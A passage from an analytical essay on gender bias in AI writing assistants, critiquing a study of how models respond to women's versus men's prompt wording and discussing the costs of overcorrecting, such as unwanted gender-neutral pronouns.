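Another possible explanation for the gap is that models mirror the user's style. Van Koevering and Field argue that mirroring can't explain it, because the complexity of a prompt never explained more than 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. But this limit doesn't rule mirroring out, because replies vary for many reasons, such as the subject of the email, and the two kinds of wording may account for only a small part of that variation. If they account for 3% of the variation in formality, a prompt style that explains 4% could in principle be behind the whole gap. The result for politeness is better evidence against simple mirroring, since the prompts with women's wording contained at least seven times as many polite expressions but the replies were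 no more polite.

Some of the gap may come from text outside the document the user asked for. In the example that Van Koevering and Field print, the prompt "Let's compose an email together" gets a reply that starts "I'd be happy to help you", followed by the draft. If they scored the whole reply, that opening would make the email look less formal, although no user would send it to a colleague.

It also isn't clear that a plainer email is a worse one. In *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), Van Koevering says an AI judge usually found the replies to men's wording more authoritative and competent. Human colleagues might disagree, since many people like an email they can read quickly. The rewritten prompts were also probably more extreme than real ones, since only about 5% of the full-sentence requests in the researchers' main source had hedges and fewer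 than 1% had tag questions.

A fix for gender stereotyping could easily override what the user wants. Someone who asks for a "lovely" email may want a warm one, and a system that standardised every prompt would ignore that request. Van Koevering and Field warn against such paternalism and would prefer models to write for the document's audience. Users can get some of the benefit now by adding a phrase such as "formal, for the board", but Van Koevering and Field reasonably object to making users do the extra work.

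### The missing evidence on too much debiasing

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of what unwanted neutral wording costs users. Kotek and colleagues noticed that Gemini changed "he" to "they" for a florist, but they didn't ask the writer whether it mattered. Sitaram and colleagues' raters scored the quality of summaries, not the time needed to correct them. Google's figure of under 1% counts the suggestions that Smart Compose withheld and doesn't measure users' annoyance.

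The average time users spend correcting drafts could well be tiny. If one draft in 200 needed 30 seconds of correction, the average would be 0.15 seconds per draft. But the average is misleading because the same people would have to make corrections repeatedly: novelists, people who write about men in jobs associated with women, and people who have had to insist on their own pronouns.

A company with a writing tool could easily measure how its gender defaults affect users. It could assign different defaults at random and record how often users change "they" to "he" or "she", how often they change one gender to the other, and how long these changes take. It should also ask a sample of users whether they were satisfied, since some will give up and accept a text they don't like.

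A developer who fixed only what users complained about would probably correct wrong pronouns but leave stereotyped career and salary advice unchanged. This is because a user who wrote "he" and got "they" can see the mistake, but a girl who gets advice about nursing doesn't see what ChatGPT told a boy.
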